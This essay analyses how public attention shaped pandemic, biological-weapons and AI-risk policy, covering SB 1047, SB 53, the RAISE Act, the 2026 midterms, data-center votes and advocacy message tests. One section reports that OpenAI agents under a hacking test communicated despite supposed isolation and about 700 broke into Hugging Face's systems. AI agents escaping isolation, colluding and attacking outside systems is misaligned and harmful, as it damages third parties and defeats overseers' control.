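European leaders proposed a pandemic treaty in late 2020, and WHO's members agreed to negotiate one in December 2021, while the Omicron variant was spreading. Diplomats and health officials did most of the negotiating as public interest faded. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed and 11 abstained.

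Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO as they produced them, at least half of it free. In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from new pathogens. The assembly left the details of this exchange to an annex, with a target date of May 2026. Countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is adopted, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications. WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 and took about 18 months to get them, so the Pandemic Agreement will not take effect for some time.

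The hardest dispute was about fairness. Many poorer countries had waited months for COVID-19 vaccines and wanted a firm promise of supplies before they handed over samples. Countries with large drug industries resisted binding obligations. The United States had left the talks in January 2025 and left WHO a year later.

Much of the public attention the agreement attracted was hostile. Opponents claimed that WHO would be able to impose lockdowns or vaccination, although the text expressly denies it that power. More attention might have pushed governments to finish sooner, but it could just as easily have deterred some of them. Disagreement between states explains the delays better than public indifference does.

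### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly 190 countries have joined, but the office that supports it is tiny.

| Body | Main work | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation Support Unit, Biological Weapons Convention | Organises meetings and collects countries' annual declarations | 4 | $2 million a year |
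| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Inspects chemical plants and checks the destruction of weapons | 500 | €80 million a year |
| UN climate change secretariat | Supports climate negotiations and national reporting | 450 | €81.5 million in core funding for 2026 and 2027 together |

The chemical weapons body has more staff than the biological one because the chemical treaty provides for inspections, which need inspectors, and the biological treaty doesn't. The chemical weapons body is also about as well staffed as the climate secretariat, even though people rarely name chemical weapons when pollsters ask about top problems. The gap between the first and last rows is therefore not proof that the world cares more about the climate.

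Countries spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence programme. The anthrax letters arrived two months later. That December, when Americans were probably more worried about biological attack than ever before, the US delegation proposed ending the negotiations, and the conference broke up without agreement. A new working group, set up in 2022, had also failed to agree on reforms by the end of 2024.

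The public was paying attention in 2001, but that did little to help. Inspecting biological work is hard because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and any country that objects can block a decision. A larger budget would be a much smaller request than inspections. A few million dollars a year is trivial for a large government, so a little public embarrassment might help secure the money.

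### How much does low attention explain?

Preparedness benefits everyone a little, so no group gains enough from it to lobby as hard as an oil company lobbies on climate policy. This explains why preparedness is always short of money outside emergencies, and why DNA screening, which some companies stood to gain from, did better. It can't explain why Congress renewed its preparedness law in 2019 but not in 2023, since the benefits were spread just as widely both times.

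Budget rules make fading attention more damaging. BioShield's ten-year fund sustained the programme through years when few people were thinking about anthrax, but since that money ran out, it has had to compete for funds every year. A law that expires every five years creates a similar problem, because each renewal gives opponents a chance to attach unrelated demands. A later Congress can undo even long commitments, as the repeal of the clean energy credits showed.

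Distrust of health agencies better explains what has happened since 2020, including the party-line votes and the cancelled vaccine projects. Drawing more public attention to pandemics wouldn't obviously help, because some of the people who pay the most attention to them trust the agencies least.

Low attention seems to matter most where a policy needs Congress. A president can attach conditions to federal grants without a vote, and both Biden and Trump did so for DNA orders. Binding privately funded laboratories takes a law, and its supporters need time in a Congress that has many other, more popular subjects to deal with. The screening bills have sponsors in both parties and the backing of major manufacturers, but they will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. If the next Congress passes a version while most voters have still never heard of DNA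 screening, that will suggest public indifference delayed the law but didn't prevent it.

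## Has growing public concern changed AI policy?

The main rules on catastrophic risk from AI came before the recent rise in public concern. The European Union passed its AI law in 2024, and California and New York passed theirs in 2025, when hardly any voters named AI as a top issue. In 2026 concern grew, and AI became a prominent subject in the November midterm elections. But the clearest results of this concern so far are local limits on data centers.

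### The laws that came first

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a company whose model helped cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously supported it after winning changes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

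Newsom could have cited a poll to justify either signing or vetoing SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, put support for the bill among Californians at between 59% and 70% that summer, while the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, put it at 28%. The questions were worded very differently, and most people had probably never heard of the bill before being polled.

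In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, as part of the same budget bill that cut the clean energy credits. On 1 July, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Fewer senators opposed the idea than that vote suggests. A compromise had collapsed the evening before, when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, decided that it didn't protect children and musicians well enough. Because the ban was then certain to fail, even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

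Few voters were following the debate over the ban, and few people mentioned technology in Gallup's polls that spring. AI companies that wanted the ban lost to other well-organised insiders, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who wanted to keep their states' powers, as well as child safety groups and the music industry.

California then passed SB 53, a weaker bill that Anthropic endorsed. Newsom signed it in September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the earlier one, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law leaves out the vetoed bill's audits and shutdown requirement, and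 its maximum fine of $1 million is trivial for developers this large.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

President Trump, by contrast, tried to limit state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so he also asked advisers to draft a bill that would override them. He told the advisers that the bill should not override state laws on child safety or most state laws on data centers. Politicians had reason to fear a public reaction on both subjects.

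The table sets the main American decisions beside the nearest polls.

| Date | Decision | Opinion at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 36% concerned that AI could end the human race, down from 46% in 2023 (YouGov) |
| July 2025 | Senate removes the ban on state AI laws | 44% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac, April) |
| September to December 2025 | California and New York laws signed, then the federal order against state laws | 52% more concerned than excited in 2023, with no rise by 2026 (Pew) |
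| November 2026 | Local voters restrict data centers, and California sues OpenAI | 53% expect more harm than good (Quinnipiac, September), and 1% name technology as the top problem (Gallup, October) |

Concern about extinction was falling when California's legislature passed its strictest bill, so rising concern can't explain the bill's passage. Quiet politics fits the two Californian bills better, because the governor vetoed the one that most of the industry fought and signed the one that some companies could accept. Public opinion may still have helped a little, since a politician takes little political risk by signing a popular but obscure law.

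The European Commission proposed the AI Act even earlier, in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models while debating it. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including the risk of losing control of a model. The Commission can fine them from August 2026.

The delays mostly affect other parts of the Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards weren't ready. Europeans are far more likely to encounter a hiring algorithm than a rogue model, so the proposal to delay the hiring rules is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments neglect catastrophic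 risks because voters rarely think about them.

### How salient AI was before the midterms

In July 2026, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to talk about (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). Some 29% said the economy, 9% government ethics and reform, and 7% immigration. AI is not on the published list, which includes every answer that reached 4%.

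The same survey suggests that neither party had yet gained a clear advantage on the issue. On policies related to AI, 22% of adults agreed with the Democrats, 23% with the Republicans and 51% with neither. The next highest share for "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit.

People who work in Congress didn't expect AI to matter much either. In spring 2026, Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, asked senior staff which three issues would be most important to voters in November. Inflation was chosen by 93% and AI or data centers by 6%, with almost no difference between Democratic and Republican staff. (The results contain at least one misprint, since the overall figure for crime is higher than the figure for either party, so small numbers deserve some caution.)

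Staff may have been right. In The Argument's poll, also from 2026, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. But the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* found that in states with close Senate races, 55% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. A senator's adviser could reasonably have concluded from these results that voters disliked AI but would vote on prices.

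### What AI money bought

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, tried to shape the next Congress's views on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

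More than a quarter of that money was spent on a single primary, in which Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him.

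Bores lost in June, but the network that backed him spent nearly twice as much as the one that opposed him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The result therefore isn't evidence that voters rejected AI regulation, or that industry money can reliably defeat a candidate who supports it. It may still have served as a warning to other legislators. Sledge describes a strategy, borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, of punishing a few opponents heavily. If it worked, some legislators would have decided not to introduce bills, and there is no way to count how many.

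After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

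Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, but this proves little about AI because Republicans were losing close races almost everywhere. Voters also had little chance to react to the networks' views on AI, because the networks' advertisements largely avoided the subject (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). A network that gives money to safe incumbents is probably trying to win goodwill in Congress, and the election results can't show whether it succeeded.

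The campaign against data centers was larger and more open. Democratic candidates and groups allied with them spent $140 million on advertisements attacking data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That is well over the $79 million that the AI super PACs spent on everything. (Elon Musk gave more than $400 million, mostly to help Republicans, but he has many interests besides AI.)

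### Data centers as a local issue

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), which tracked every result, puts the typical winning share at about 77%. Other counts are slightly lower, such as 40 of 41, apparently because they include fewer measures.

Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, forced a vote after their council rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centers. Voters overturned the rezoning with about 80% of the vote, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through over the summer.

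Only about 260,000 people voted across the 47 measures, in places where residents had often organised because a developer was interested. The results are good evidence of what people do when someone proposes a data center nearby, but weaker evidence about the country as a whole.

Voters are much more likely to oppose data centers close to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly on data centers across the country, with 40% in favor and 40% opposed, but 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% in their own town. The local votes followed a similar pattern. The restrictive side averaged 81% on advisory questions about whether people wanted data centers in their area, and 51% on rules about planning procedure.

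Most of the concerns people raise about data centers have little to do with what AI might become. In a survey by the polling firm TrueDot, the leading worry was higher electricity bills, at 23%. Harms from AI itself and strain on the power grid were each at 15%, just ahead of water use. When researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, as reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Some of this opposition is existing environmental concern that people now direct at data centers.

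### Where the 56% comes from

In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and 33% called them a major one. Because the poll grouped the two together, the combined 56% includes any voters who were angry about their power bills but had no opinion on AI. After the election, a headline claimed that 56% of voters had cited AI in their vote, and EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026), a post by a privacy group, repeated the claim without naming a poll.

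Voters in the same poll could also call any number of issues a major factor, and many more chose government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) than AI and data centers.

TrueDot tested the effect of question wording by interviewing 1,952 registered voters just before the election and splitting them at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% answered "a lot" or "some". If the NBC question inflated its result by the same proportion, the 56% would fall to about 32%, but the two questions differ too much for a firm correction.

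| Poll | What counted | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, asked directly | Data center positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, after a yes-or-no question | Data center positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
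| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial factor | 23% |
| TrueDot | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |

OpenAI, which paid for the TrueDot survey, had an interest in making data centers look unimportant to voters. But an October NBC poll also found that 3% of voters named AI data centers the most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The AP Voter Poll is harder to dismiss as a small or unusual sample, since it covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

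Reason points out that even 3% is a large change from 2024, when essentially nobody would have named data centers. The issue that became more salient in 2026 was therefore data centers, and it rose only from almost nothing to a few percent.

### Would the Democrats have won anyway?

Democrats took both chambers of Congress and at least five governorships, including those of Texas, Georgia and Ohio. The winners in those three states included hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers.

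A Democratic win was likely even without any of this. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, adds high prices and the war in Iran as reasons, though the scale of the victory surprised him. In July, 34% of Americans approved of President Trump's performance. CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad, or whose finances had got worse over the past two years, voted for Democrats.

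Several figures do not isolate the effect of AI. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in competitive areas. But *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in the NBC exit poll preferred Democrats on nearly every issue, so the lead on data centers could simply reflect the party's general popularity.

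Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". It concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose. To support that, it would have to show what share of the Republicans who won were boosters too. If that share was also about 87%, being a booster made no difference. (The article's arithmetic is careless elsewhere as well, since it describes two out of five defeated senators as 60%.)

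In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. But 62% of Republicans also opposed one, and Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party, so most Republicans who opposed data centers didn't switch parties because of them.

Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, which is the main evidence against a large effect. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so attacking them no longer set anyone apart. These candidates may also have been running in places that were harder to win.

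A small effect could still have mattered in close races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". That margin would disappear if about 2.5% of voters switched sides. Data centers might have swayed that many, but so might several other issues, and nobody has compared otherwise similar races with and without a data center dispute. Most likely, data centers helped Democrats somewhat by giving voters a visible example of rising costs, and fear of catastrophe had very little to do with it.

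### The Hugging Face break-in as a focusing event

Something close to a focusing event for AI also happened that summer. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". For people who worry about losing control of AI, it was an unusually clear example of their concern.

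The polls show little sign of a public reaction, since Americans were no more likely in September than in March to expect AI to harm their daily lives. The attack hit a platform that few voters use, killed no one, and did little visible damage, so it was much less alarming than the anthrax letters or an Ebola case in Dallas.

Politicians' behaviour before the election supports the same conclusion. When Republicans in Congress tried to improve their standing on AI, they proposed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. It failed. Husted, its Senate sponsor, was responding to the attack over electricity that was hurting him.

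The most forceful official response came from California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November, nearly two weeks after the election. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A state can sue without passing a new law, which makes lawsuits especially useful when the federal government opposes state regulation. If California wins, other developers may have to take more care even if voters aren't paying attention.

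So far, the incident has served more as evidence in an argument among specialists than as a shock to the public. But it is too early to say that it changed nothing, because legislators need months to turn an event into a law, and most state legislatures don't meet again until January 2027. Organised groups are also ready to use the incident, and Birkland found that such groups were important after other disasters.

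### Which worries became rules

Existing rules don't match the worries people report. The clearest policy response has been to data centers, because residents can vote on them directly and councils can refuse permission to build them. Local bans might slow AI development slightly if enough places adopt them, but they don't require anyone to test a model, and developers can often build elsewhere.

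Worry about children has also affected policy. In October 2025, Newsom signed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine, though he rejected a much stricter bill on children's chatbots the same day. Child safety also helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws, and the president's order made an exception for it.

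More Americans expect job losses from AI than any other harm, but few laws address this concern. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers in the state from relying entirely on software to discipline or fire workers. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI, although fewer people worry about it.

Cost probably explains much of this. A law on catastrophic risk applies to a few rich companies, some of which already publish safety plans and would like their competitors to do the same. A law that protects jobs would bind almost every large employer, and employers are well organised. The laws on catastrophic risk are also mild. They mostly require companies to explain what they are doing, and neither American law lets a regulator block a dangerous model before release.

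### Lobbying, Washington and China

Companies that opposed regulation had more success with governors than with voters. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, and the RAISE Act was weakened after the legislature passed it and before New York's governor signed it. Lobbying may not have been decisive in either case, since Newsom had his own objections to SB 1047, which some academics shared. But each version that became law required less of companies than the one before it.

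The White House has been a bigger obstacle to a national law. Trump has been enthusiastic about AI and data centers, and wrote in August that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and the Massachusetts researchers argue that the party now has an electoral reason to put AI regulation on the agenda. But Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The bill that would most help Democrats with voters would also be about electricity prices.

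The usual argument against regulating AI companies is rivalry with China. Trump's order presented state laws as a threat to American leadership in AI, and European leaders have worried about falling behind the United States and China. The argument has clearly influenced Washington, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the same week that he signed the order, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China more powerful AI chips than before, which is hard to reconcile with putting the race first. China also regulates its own industry, and has required companies to register public chatbots with the government since 2023.

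Competition with China may still limit how much public opinion influences AI policy. When Quinnipiac found overwhelming support for safety standards in September, its question mentioned slower development but not competition with China, the drawback that opponents of a national law would raise first.

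## Would raising public concern help or do harm?

People who want stronger rules on AI disagree about whether to involve the public. Some campaign openly about extinction. Others start with harms that voters already worry about, or try to persuade officials and companies in private.

### The three strategies

PauseAI, a volunteer movement founded in 2023, wants the world to halt work on the most capable AI systems "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control" (*Theory of Change*). It hopes to achieve this through an international treaty, and its volunteers protest and lobby politicians to start negotiations. Its leaders think that many politicians have already heard good arguments but gain nothing by acting on them. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe a conference in Brussels where Saskia Bricmont,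 a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support.

ControlAI, a non-profit, also warns the public about extinction, but it focuses more on warning legislators directly. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to ControlAI (2026). More than 110 British lawmakers have joined its campaign to recognise superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a national security threat, according to its *2025 Impact report*. ControlAI sees lack of awareness as the main obstacle, whereas PauseAI thinks an informed politician may still do nothing without pressure from voters.

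The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, makes a similar case to a wide audience. In September its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, warned that unchecked AI development could lead to machines running civilisation (Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026)).

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue for starting with nearer harms. They say three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public, and that people respond better to threats to their jobs, children and relationships. Anger about teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots, for example, could lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that politicians might settle for age limits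 instead.

Supporters of quiet influence have less reason to publish their strategy. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* relays their main argument, that a public campaign gathers political support that more skilled operators can take over for their own ends, while private negotiation is better protected. The rules on DNA orders and California's SB 53 show that insiders can get safeguards without much public attention. But companies are better represented in private meetings. At Britain's technology ministry, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

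### Which warnings move people

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their argument on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers have an interest in the result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to engage the public on AI risk, and their co-authors come from the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 online questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

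Jobs came first and children second, and all three messages about children did well. Existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's summary, it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was second-worst in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, measures how messages compare with one another. The simplest version of the score for a message is

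$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as most compelling} - \text{times picked as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so one that respondents picked as most compelling 700 times and as least compelling 1,050 times would score −0.1. Respondents chose one "most" and one "least" compelling message in every question. If all messages appear equally often, their scores must therefore average zero, and some message must rank last even if all 18 are persuasive. The test is good evidence that Americans found the existential messages weaker than the ones about jobs, but it can't show that the existential messages failed to persuade people.

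The test also did not measure whether anyone acted. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Three messages per theme are a small sample of what a campaign could say. One unpopular message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average score for the mental health theme, which was about zero without it.

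The paper also draws on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues used 15 questions about attitudes to sort respondents into 20 groups, then recommended that campaigners focus on two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily and fear for their own jobs, while "World Guardians" are older, richer and more worried about society. The researchers chose these groups partly because their members already vote, protest or sign petitions, so the survey doesn't show that worry about AI makes people politically active.

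Extinction also came last in a British trial. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the results on an index where environmental harms scored 100: job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The American test had no environmental theme, which may be why jobs came first there. More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the lab had warned in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment may not mobilise people outside it.

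*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment in which far fewer people acted than said they would. In late 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy had the chance to support a petition on AI and automation. About 43% said they intended to sign, and about 3% signed on the petition website. Some participants had first read a made-up politician's statement about AI's economic effects. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but the paper concludes that political statements about AI made people less willing to take part overall. The experiment didn't cover extinction, and it took place before concern about AI rose in 2026.

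More recent focus groups suggest that campaigners can combine nearer harms with catastrophic ones. In July and August 2026, conservative and liberal men and women rated messages as they listened to them (Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026)). The first script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. The second-round script replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

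Engagious gives no sample size or scores, and the second script had other changes, so the story of the break-in may not be the only reason it did better. Participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and mandatory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If that is typical, campaigners can win support for safeguards without first persuading people that AI might kill everyone. But they still need people to care enough to press for the safeguards, and none of these tests followed participants long enough to see whether they did.

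### A talk about extinction at Harvard

People who choose to hear the full argument about extinction can find it persuasive. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

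Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose by only 6 points, to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the effect because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range.

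| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most, so campaigners may achieve more by reaching new people than by repeating the argument to the same ones. The result for experts is based on only two people. But even the newcomers had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% of the matched participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

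The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard the talk, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the matched results. Soares, who gave the talk, also helped write the study. Most importantly, Kestin and Soares did not test whether the new estimates lasted or led anyone to act. Their results don't conflict with the message tests, because an hour of discussion can persuade willing listeners even if a single sentence about extinction rarely attracts them.

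### Does contacting legislators work?

Good experimental evidence shows that contact from voters can change how legislators vote, but it comes from other issues. In *Call Your Legislator*, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly chose which Michigan legislators would receive phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Few people oppose action against bullying, so calls about AI would probably have less effect where companies are lobbying on the other side.

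Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy for *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). Stories and expert information both made legislators more likely to engage with the material. But the emails came from a think tank, and the experiment measured engagement rather than votes, so it is better evidence about the effect of briefings than about pressure from constituents. Comparable experiments on pandemic policy are hard to find.

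ControlAI's record in Britain is encouraging but less conclusive. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the group's recruitment of parliamentarians with that of eight earlier British campaigns, including the one for the Climate Change Act, and recommends more funding. ControlAI's campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI models in an emergency. But signing a statement is easy for a politician, and a comparison of campaigns can't show what these politicians would have done without ControlAI.

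Volunteers' experiences suggest that even a few messages to politicians might be noticed because so few people send any. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one Australian volunteer recalls a politician's staff saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. Another says a single letter from Tasmania was enough to prompt the offer of a meeting. These are anecdotes from committed campaigners, but they fit the finding that politicians misjudge public opinion partly because they hear from so few voters.

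### How a campaign could backfire

Party polarisation has badly damaged efforts to address climate change, and opinion on AI has already begun to divide by party. Campaigners try to prevent this by recruiting across the political spectrum. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is endorsed by the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, but also by a technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Battiston and colleagues found that political statements about AI brought opinions closer together, because each statement had more effect on people who initially disagreed with it. But no real politician had made those statements, so participants had no party leader to follow or oppose. If a president attacks a non-partisan campaign, voters can come to see it as partisan.

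Protest carries a similar risk. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomised test in which 2,573 British adults each read a news article about a disruptive protest and 649 did not. The articles made the environment more salient and increased support for environmental policies, but made people less likely to see themselves as environmentalists. Disruptive protests may therefore increase support for a cause while making it harder to recruit people to it.

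Public pressure can also produce the wrong rules. *Go Mobilize* presents the campaign against genetically modified crops as a model for AI, because small protests helped bring about a de facto moratorium on new approvals in Europe in the late 1990s. But major scientific reviews have since found that approved modified crops are as safe to eat as conventional ones. The campaign is therefore also a warning, since it succeeded even though the public was wrong about the danger.

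The concern with AI is that voters will block a local data center, or politicians will restrict children's chatbots, and then consider the problem solved. One PauseAI organiser in Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. Companies could exploit this by offering to regulate themselves, then using the new rules to shut out competitors while continuing their own research.

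da Rui and Fournes reply that PauseAI organises around one clear demand, a binding treaty, and can withdraw its name from local groups that drift away from it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* instead proposes a division of labour in which the public makes the problem impossible to ignore and experts write the rules. Its main example is Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a teenager who died after seeing harmful material online. The government later extended the Act to AI chatbots. That is evidence that a law about one harm can grow, but so far it has grown to cover other harmful content, which is still a long way from testing models for catastrophic abilities.

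Frightening messages may also leave people feeling helpless. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries for *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). Messages about the grim consequences of climate change did the most to get people to share information online, but they made people put less effort into a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that reminders of death make people similarly defensive about AI, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly.

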